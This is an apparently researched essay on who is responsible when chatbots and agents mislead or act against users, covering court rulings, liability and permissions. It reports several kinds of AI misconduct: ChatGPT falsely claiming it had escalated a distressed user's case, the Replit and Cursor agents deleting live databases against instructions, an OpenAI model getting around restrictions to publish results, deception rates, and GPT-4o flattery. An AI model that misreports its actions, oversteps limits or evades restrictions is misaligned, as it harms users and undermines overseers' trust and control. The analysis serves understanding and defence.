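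Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The judges replied that the company had decided to put the chatbot on its website and had enough control over what it told people. After the association complained, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers by instructing the chatbot to respond neutrally and filtering out the German word for a medical specialist. The judges compared the chatbot with an online contract generator, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed to the company offering it. They acknowledged that the generator used passages people had written, but thought this made no difference because both programs handled each request without human involvement.

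The filter is weaker evidence of control than the judges suggest, because it shows only that a company can block a falsehood it already knows about. The next falsehood may concern prices or side effects. But the ruling also rests on the judges' view that the answers were the company's own conduct, so the company could not escape liability by showing that it had supervised a third party carefully. The judges added that the company would have failed such a duty-of-care test anyway, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and Aesthetify itself advertised those of its other doctors.

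The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. Patients received nothing because the association had not sued for compensation. A patient who chose the clinic because of the chatbot's answer would have to bring her own case for compensation. The lawyer Marian Klingebiel, who analyzes the ruling in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), thinks the principle may extend to other areas of law, including claims for damages. The ruling was not final as of June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

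DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the German and Canadian cases may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell people. Strict liability describes the German case better, since Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same position as Rivers. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* says a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI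 agents* (2026) notes that this guidance is not legally binding. The consumer law behind it is binding, and Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a retailer's worldwide turnover.

### When the chatbot is not speaking about its own company

All these rules fit a company whose chatbot describes the company's own fares, policies or staff. The father who asked a general chatbot about fever medicine is in a different position, and a Chinese case suggests how he might do in court. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app produced a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, seeking nearly ¥10,000 according to Sixth Tone, and lost in January 2026.

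The Hangzhou court reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Rivers also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate entity, so Air Canada had to pay, but in Hangzhou the chatbot's lack of legal standing helped the company. The results are easier to reconcile given that Air Canada decides its own refund policy and had put the chatbot there to explain it, whereas the Hangzhou developer had no say over where a university has its campuses. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, Chinese courts ask whether the provider of such a service was at fault, and an error alone does not prove that it was.

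### What a disclaimer changes

A notice such as "This assistant can make mistakes" accurately warns users that an answer may be wrong, but its effect on who pays is less certain. Sookman told National Magazine that a customer who knew she was dealing with an AI might find it harder to show that relying on it was reasonable, which she must do to prove negligent misrepresentation. In the Hangzhou case, warnings to users helped the developer's defence.

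The judges in Hamm rejected a similar argument. Aesthetify had claimed that people know chatbots make errors and would also look at the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that many consumers trust computer-generated answers more than human ones, because they think machines err less often than people. The judges cited no evidence for this, and it may be less true each year. They argued more convincingly that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to its customers if customers generally distrusted such answers.

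Google made a similar argument about its AI search summaries and lost in another German court in June 2026. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how the court rejected the argument that "users can check for themselves". ASIS International reports that the court also found a disclaimer insufficient, and that Google plans to appeal. A warning to readers is a poor defence against a claim by someone the summary falsely describes, because that person may never have seen the warning and readers may believe the summary anyway.

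A more specific notice might have helped Air Canada. Rivers pointed out that Air Canada had not told Moffatt which part of the website to believe. If the chatbot had added that only the linked page set out the refund rules, Moffatt would have had a reason to open it. A general warning that the chatbot may be wrong doesn't direct customers to the right page, and they will soon stop reading it if it appears under every answer.

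Lawmakers could also stop companies from using disclaimers this way. In New York, *Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate website) would bar a company that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for misleading information that causes a customer financial loss. Under the Senate version, a company could not escape liability just by telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Neither bill is law, and BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists the Senate bill as in committee in January 2026.

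The New York Assembly bill would spare a company from liability if it corrects the information and substantially cures the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot on 5 February 2023, and three days later an employee admitted the mistake. Under a similar rule, the airline would have had until early March to fix the chatbot and refund about $650.

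## The chatbot that reports on itself: Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

When a chatbot claims to have just done something, the user, unlike Jake Moffatt, rarely has another page to check. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter on the outskirts of Toronto, asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had, but it had no way to do so.

For three weeks, Brooks believed he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a force-field vest. He had no history of mental illness and formed this belief over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* alleges that the conversation began with a question about pi, and that ChatGPT named his theory "chronoarithmics" and helped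 him write warnings to the National Security Agency and other bodies.

According to the complaint, Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether all this was real. Once he asked if it was stuck in a "role playing loop", and it replied that it was not. All of these checks relied on the system he doubted. When he described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that they were true at close to 0%. Gemini can be wrong too, but it was not continuing a conversation in which it had already answered yes dozens of times.

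### The report that OpenAI never received

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened once Brooks understood that the discovery was false. Brooks wrote that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI immediately, and ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks asked whether that was true, ChatGPT said that his language of distress had automatically triggered a "moderation flag" and that it had also triggered one manually.

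A few hours later he asked for the status of the report. ChatGPT replied that there were now "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. In a longer excerpt of the reply quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT also listed the categories of the incident, such as psychological harm and false technical validation, and said that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session manually.

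None of this had happened. ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports, from Adler's analysis, that the chatbot also could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. So even if they had flagged the conversation, ChatGPT would have been right only by luck. They probably had not, since Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times found that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress.

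The claims were convincing enough that Adler began to doubt what he knew. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. This was a sound way to check because the people who answered knew what functions the system had. Most users can't check this way because they don't have former colleagues at OpenAI.

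Adler mentions another distressed user who made the same mistake as Brooks. This man, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

### Writing to support

Brooks then emailed OpenAI's support team, which could actually receive his report. He described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected that his complaint was not about personality settings and asked for someone in Trust and Safety or the legal department. In the next reply, support explained that chatbots sometimes hallucinate and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down.

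The complaint also describes a later, better reply in which a support agent admitted that Brooks's experience pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards". It is not clear what OpenAI did next. Still, Brooks learned more from the earlier, useless replies than from ChatGPT's status reports, because the replies at least showed him that nobody had grasped the problem. ChatGPT's invented incident report would have given him a reason to stop writing to OpenAI.

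Adler also ran software that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect unhealthy patterns in chatbot replies. In one conversation with GPT-4o, a model prone to flattery, it flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validating Brooks and 86% for unwavering agreement. These flags were real, but Adler produced them months afterwards. OpenAI could have run the same software in May, and somebody might then have seen the conversation without Brooks having to ask.

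An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. The published statement does not mention the false claims of escalation. Those claims need a separate remedy, because a chatbot that is gentle with a distressed user can still falsely tell him that help is on its way.

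### The lawsuit

Brooks alleges that OpenAI released a product it knew to be sycophantic and dangerous without warning its users. He wants damages and an order requiring safeguards. No court has decided whether he is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including his, and paused them until a judge was assigned to run them. According to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), OpenAI supported the petition and two other plaintiffs opposed it. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that the cases will proceed together in San Francisco. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI there.

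OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The label matters because product liability law traditionally covers products and not services, and as of May it was unsettled which of these ChatGPT is. Several paragraphs of Brooks's complaint are about the invented escalation, so the article is wrong about his case when it says the coordinated cases have nothing to do with hallucinated facts.

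Those paragraphs might suit a claim like Moffatt's better than a claim about defective design, because OpenAI decides what happens to reports of harm just as Air Canada decides its refund policy. But Brooks would have trouble showing what he lost by relying on the false reports, since he soon wrote to support anyway.

### Why a chatbot can claim an action it has not taken

A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose the text ends with a customer writing "please escalate this". Human support agents have answered that request many times, usually by saying that they have escalated it, and models learn from text like theirs. The agents were able to escalate requests, but a model can learn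 to write "I have escalated it" without that ability, because the words can become likely even when no escalation has happened.

Each reply then becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once ChatGPT had written that it had filed a report, a plausible answer to a question about the report's status would include categories and a severity level. This probably explains why its account grew more detailed as Brooks pressed it, although nobody has published an analysis of what happened inside the model during his conversation. Further training can teach a model to say that it cannot file such reports, but only as a learned tendency.

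A model needs a *tool call* to act on anything outside the conversation. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "create ticket" with the text of the complaint. Separate software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model can then describe. The description may still be false, but the result is a record that the model did not write. A user can conclude more if she sees that record than if she sees only the description.

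| What the user sees | What produced it | Could she see it if nobody had filed a report? |
|---|---|---|
| "I have escalated this." | The model | Yes |
| The same sentence with a ticket number | The model, which may have copied the number from a tool's result or invented it | Yes |
| A log of the tool call and its result | The software that ran the tool | Only if the software or its log is faulty |
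| The ticket itself, on the support desk's own page | The system that received the report | Hardly, though it doesn't show that anyone has read it |

When Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof, it gave him more text, so he never got below the second row of the table. An email is not always proof either. Cursor's AI support bot, Sam, emailed customers about a policy that did not exist.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with the first row. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot can file reports. Suppose also that, when asked, chatbots that can file reports say "I have escalated this" 95% of the time, and chatbots that can't say it 90% of the time. Hearing the sentence should then raise her estimate only to 51%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90). If a ticket appears on the support page in 95% of cases where a report exists and 1% of cases where none does, seeing one should raise a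 50% estimate that a report exists to 99%. These figures are invented, but in general a statement is evidence to the extent that the user would be less likely to hear it if it were false.

### How often models do this

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found similar behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025) describes a conversation in which the model was asked for a prime number. It claimed to have run a program to find one, although it had no tool for running code. When told that the number was not prime, it blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have done the work on a laptop outside ChatGPT. The researchers collected more than a thousand conversations, some written by people and some by another AI system that was trying to provoke such claims, so the sample does not show how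 often an ordinary user would encounter them.

They did suggest a cause that applies to other models. The software discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how the model had reached an earlier answer, it could only give a plausible account.

The system card for GPT-5, the testing report OpenAI released with the model, gives deception rates for GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, a monitor judged 4.8% of o3's responses deceptive, against 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning on. The rates were far higher in tests where the model could not do what the user wanted. When the browsing tool was broken, o3 misled the user 61% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 11% of the time. On impossible coding tasks, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5.

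The broken-tool test matches Brooks's case more closely, because he asked for something ChatGPT could not do. A user who knows only that 2% of responses are deceptive will trust the chatbot too much when a tool fails. The drop from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 is still a useful improvement. If those rates replace the 90% in the calculation above, a chatbot's statement "I have escalated this" raises the probability that it really did from 50% to 61% for o3 and to 90% for GPT-5. A 90% probability is good enough for a lost parcel but not for a report that someone is in danger. Both models are now old, and the calculation assumes that false claims of escalation are as common as false claims about browsing, which nobody has shown.

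### Displayed reasoning as evidence

Many chatbots display some reasoning before they answer, and a user might hope to learn from it what the system did. OpenAI used a monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning for this purpose. The reasoning is useful, but the model generates it token by token, as it does the answer, and it can leave out something that influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases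 and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning also tended to be longer when it left the hint out. This is a problem because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident.

A model may also describe a method it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), another group at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not how it reached the answer.

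Displayed reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR (2025) replaced such hints with clues that took several steps to work out, and the models then almost always wrote the steps in their reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needed it to do the task. ChatGPT did not need it for its status report, because a model can claim an escalation without reasoning through one. ChatGPT has also generally shown users a summary of its reasoning, which can leave out still more.

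### When a self-report can carry weight

Models seem to have some access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions about itself were correct 49% of the time and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were correct 32% of the time, so Llama apparently had information about itself that was not in the examples. Llama's advantage held only for simple tasks.

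But even a model that could describe its own workings perfectly might have no information about whether a reviewer will read a chat, when the company will erase it, or whether a court has ordered the company to keep it. That information is in other computers, contracts and court files. When a user asks ChatGPT "is this private?", the answer can draw only on its training, OpenAI's instructions, and whatever a tool retrieves. If the answer is right because it repeats the privacy policy, the evidence for it is the policy, which the user can read directly.

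A system's statement that it offers a guarantee is not by itself evidence that the guarantee exists. The statement is more credible when someone independent has measured how often such statements are false in the same situation, or when it points the user to a record she can inspect.

The rule also applies to confessions, which are more tempting to believe. On 24 May ChatGPT told Brooks that none of the discovery had been real and listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. The Tech Justice Law Project treats the list as a sign that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his condition. The list is weak evidence of that, because ChatGPT had the details from its conversations with Brooks, which does not show that anyone at OpenAI had read them. We usually believe confessions because people stand to lose something by confessing, but ChatGPT had nothing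 to lose. Brooks was also accusing it by then, so agreeing with him meant admitting fault.

A refusal would have been safer to act on than either the confession or the status reports. If ChatGPT had told Brooks that it could not contact OpenAI and given him the support team's address, an error about its own abilities would only have led him to send an unnecessary email. Because it said it could, he spent hours waiting for a review that nobody had requested.

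## The agent that was told not to: Replit's deleted database

ChatGPT had no way to file the report that Brooks wanted. An *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, raises the opposite problem because it can do things its user has told it not to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesspeople called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it then deleted his live database.

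### The freeze

Lemkin posted about the project as he worked. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that he and the agent had greatly improved the app's main pages the day before, and that the agent had then "deleted our production database" (the one that holds the app's live data). Tom's Hardware quotes his instruction that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to *11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた*, on the Japanese technology site @IT, he told the agent eleven times not to change anything, and the agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

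Lemkin called this a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to protect live systems from changes. Software teams often enforce a freeze with a setting that rejects new changes, but Lemkin's seems to have been only a message in the chat. HackerNoon reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to complaints about code freezes by saying the company was working on a "planning/chat-only mode", which suggests that users did not have one in July.

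The agent told Lemkin that it had wiped live records for "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies", a total of about 2,400. News reports repeat these numbers, sometimes rounded, though @IT's figure of just over 1,200 records apparently covers only one of the two groups. The count comes from the agent, which was wrong about whether anyone could restore the records, so the evidence supports only an approximate total.

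The agent had told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit was wrong and "the rollback did work". Masad confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. The Stack, a technology news site, called the affair a storm in a teacup and mocked Lemkin for believing the model. The criticism is partly fair, since Replit's staff could have told him what the rollback feature covered. But a user who believed the agent might have spent days re-entering data that he could have restored in a minute.

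Obedience may not have been part of Lemkin's trust frame. In his post of 18 July he also complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", so he knew that the instruction often failed, and he kept working anyway. He probably assumed only that a disobedient agent would make unwanted edits to his code but could not destroy his data. Masad seems to have thought users were entitled to assume this, because he wrote that the deletion "should never be possible".

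### One deletion under two arrangements

Nothing in Replit's software made that assumption true. Lemkin had given the agent an *instruction*, which is part of the text the model uses to compute its next words. He needed a *permission*, a rule in the surrounding software that controls what the agent's account can do.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix an error in an app but not to change the database without asking. The quickest way to make the error disappear is to delete the customer table and create an empty one. The table below shows what happens under both arrangements when the agent tries this.

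| Step | Instruction only | Instruction and permission |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model receives** | The developer's sentence, along with the code, the error message and the request to fix it | The same |
| **What the model writes** | Usually a question to the developer, but sometimes a command to delete the table | The same |
| **What the database checks** | Whether the agent's account may delete tables. It may. | Whether the agent's account may delete tables. It may not. |
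| **What happens to the table** | The database deletes it. | The database returns an error, and the table stays. |

The developer's instruction goes to the model, not the database, so it can only make the model less likely to write the delete command. Other text in the conversation, such as the request to make the error go away, can outweigh it. Obedience is therefore a trained disposition that sometimes fails. Denying the agent's account permission to delete tables is technical enforcement, and it blocks the command even if the model has misread the instruction or lost track of it in a long conversation.

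Repeating the instruction, or writing it in capitals, may lower the failure rate. It does not change what happens in the last two rows.

### What Replit changed

Before the incident, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, according to SaaStr. Within days, Replit began giving apps two databases and restricting the agent to the one for development. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that in the first version, developers had to move changes into production by hand. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read live data only through a "read replica", a synchronised copy that can be queried but not changed, so it has no account that can carry out a command to delete a live table.

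Masad said the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically", but Replit's documentation describes an exception. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit updates the production database with any structural changes the agent made to the development database, including deleted tables. If the agent deleted a table of test customers, the user could therefore delete the real one by pressing "publish". The separation still helps because it gives the user time to notice that the customer page has stopped working, but the data is then protected by her attention rather than by limits on the agent's permissions.

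The planning-only mode applies the same idea to the freeze. HackerNoon describes it as removing the agent's ability to make destructive changes at all. Permissions enforce the freeze if the software gives the agent no tools for changing anything while the mode is on, but the freeze is still only an instruction if the software just tells the model to plan and not act. Users can't tell from the mode's button which of these it does, and even a mode with real restrictions can have faults. According to Jer Crane, a software founder, an employee of the code editor Cursor acknowledged "a critical bug" in how its Plan Mode enforced its limits, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop.

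### "Nothing happens unless I agree"

Many agents ask the user to approve each command before they run it. This creates its own trust frame, in which nothing happens unless the user agrees. The software can enforce this literally by refusing to run the command until somebody clicks. But the user also assumes that nothing harmful will happen without her knowledge, and that depends on whether she reads the command.

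Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth considering.

An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

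These testers had little to lose, because they knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, they had hardly accepted any vulnerability. A developer whose customers' records were at stake would presumably do better than 13.6%. But the stakes were the same throughout the study, so they do not explain the drop to 5%. The drop was probably due to tedium, which is also common in real projects.

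Even the literal version of the frame is false for many users. At some point, 62% of users had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These users had approved actions in advance, perhaps months earlier.

Anthropic responded by replacing most of the prompts with a *classifier*, a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. On 14 August 2026, this "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are weak evidence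 about ordinary, unflagged sessions. The comparison is also imperfect because users who choose auto mode may give Claude different work.

The classifier's 89% success rate is a large improvement on 13.6%, but it still let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. The classifier is also a trained model, so auto mode uses one disposition to check another. Anthropic acknowledges that this does not eliminate risk, and advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Those users are the kind of reviewer who missed most of the dangerous commands, although they may be more alert when reviewing three commands a week than 50 in an afternoon.

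A *sandbox*, which isolates the agent's tools from everything it should not touch, would come closer to making the frame true. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Typing "don't touch the database" takes a few seconds, which is probably why so many people rely on instructions.

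### A permission that allowed too much

Permissions fail too, most simply when somebody grants too much access. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task in a test environment in April 2026. It responded by deleting the storage volume that held the company's live data, which took nine seconds.

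Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives its model, are "advisory, not enforcing". He supports this with the agent's written confession that it had broken every rule it was given. Like ChatGPT's confession to Brooks, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it does quote one of the rules, which banned destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover databases. A sensible programmer would have applied it to them anyway, but a model may fail to do so even if it follows the rule's literal wording.

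PocketOS also had a permission system, and it worked as configured. Software at Railway, the company that hosted the database, checked the agent's access key and found that it allowed the deletion. Crane's team had created the key for managing web addresses, and Crane says nobody had told him that it could also delete live data. He blames Railway for offering no narrower keys. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

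Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. Railway (2026) announced in May that it had also changed its software to delay deletions requested by agents for 48 hours. Deletions made through its website already had that grace period.

This kind of delay protects users from mistakes they wouldn't think to forbid. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude got his files back because Dropbox, the storage service, had kept copies.

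### Told to post in one place

Copies and delays cannot undo what an agent has already published. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the challenge's rules, participants post to GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed those rules, got around restrictions that should have blocked outside access, and published its result.

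OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure did little harm because it concerned a technique for training small models, but a company's customer list would have been just as hard to take back.

This model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Earlier models had the same two instructions but gave up when they met the restrictions, so they could easily have seemed obedient. Part of their good record came from a lack of persistence, and developers are trying to make their models more persistent because users want agents that finish the job.

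OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and says training them on this skill helped. It also added a monitor that tracks each whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

### Do newer models obey better?

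Lemkin's agent is now more than a year old, and some current figures support the view that the problem is disappearing as models improve. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and the success rate was only 0.09% when the models ran without auto mode's safeguards. With those models, at least, a user's instructions evidently override a stranger's far more reliably than they once did. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparable mode, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded.

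But the agents that Lemkin, Crane and Baude used overstepped while trying to finish an ordinary task, with no attacker involved, and recent results on that kind of failure are worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's models would attack simulated targets without authorisation. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, while GPT-5.5 did so in none, in a smaller set of tests. In some tests Astra continued even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

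The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were in a simulation, so the rates do not predict how often Astra would overstep for an ordinary customer. They are still evidence against the assumption that each new model will be more obedient than the last.

OpenAI's own tests of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, support the same conclusion. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had improved at complex tasks but had become worse at staying within users' limits. It would proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside services even when that might be unsafe. It was also less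 honest than its predecessor about what it had done, so a user would have found it harder to discover that it had overstepped.

In an interview reprinted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said developers have to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. An agent that stops to ask at every obstacle is safe but not much use. If Jain is right, some of the failures come from the same training that makes agents useful, and developers can't simply train them away. OpenAI did at least measure the problem and hold the model back, while Lemkin's instruction had no such safeguards behind it.

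Even if agents steadily get better at obeying instructions, the total risk may not fall, because people give more work to an agent they have come to trust. Suppose an agent breaks an explicit instruction in one task out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tasks (1 − 0.999^1000). A model ten times as reliable has about a 10% chance over the same number of tasks, but over 10,000 tasks its chance rises to 63%. These rates are invented. With real ones, the improvement would still be worth having, because it means fewer accidents for the same amount of work, but a user still couldn't be sure that the agent wouldn't delete her customer table within the year. If the agent's account cannot delete the table, she doesn't need to know how many tasks it will do or how well it follows instructions.

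Permissions can fail too, because software has bugs and people misconfigure permissions, and OpenAI's model did get past a restriction. But an engineer can read and test a permission before the agent starts work, and can fix it for everyone once somebody finds a fault. Nobody can predict what a model will do on its 900th task by reading its weights (the numbers that training sets). Obedience also matters more when an agent is persistent, because each attempt to get around a restriction is another chance to find a gap in it.

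Database permissions can't enforce some instructions, such as "fix the error, but keep the page simple", so a user who gives one has to rely on the model's training and check the result. That is acceptable in this case because a cluttered page is easy to fix. Lemkin's freeze was different, because a database can enforce "do not delete the live data".

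## The assistant as loyal friend: GPT-4o

A database can be set to block a command, but no setting can ensure that a chatbot's advice is good for the person who asks for it. People who confide in a chatbot often assume that its advice is good for them, and those who come back every day may also assume that the same chatbot will be there tomorrow. Both assumptions proved wrong for users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. An update in April 2025 made it flatter people, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT twice, in August 2025 and February 2026.

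### The April 2025 update

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. It made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, in the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

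*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including one that began, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The model was also following an instruction, but a friend would have ignored that instruction.

The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, OpenAI uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes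 involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a woman asks whether she should lend her savings to her cousin. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third. A company can therefore end up training a model to flatter without anyone deciding that it should.

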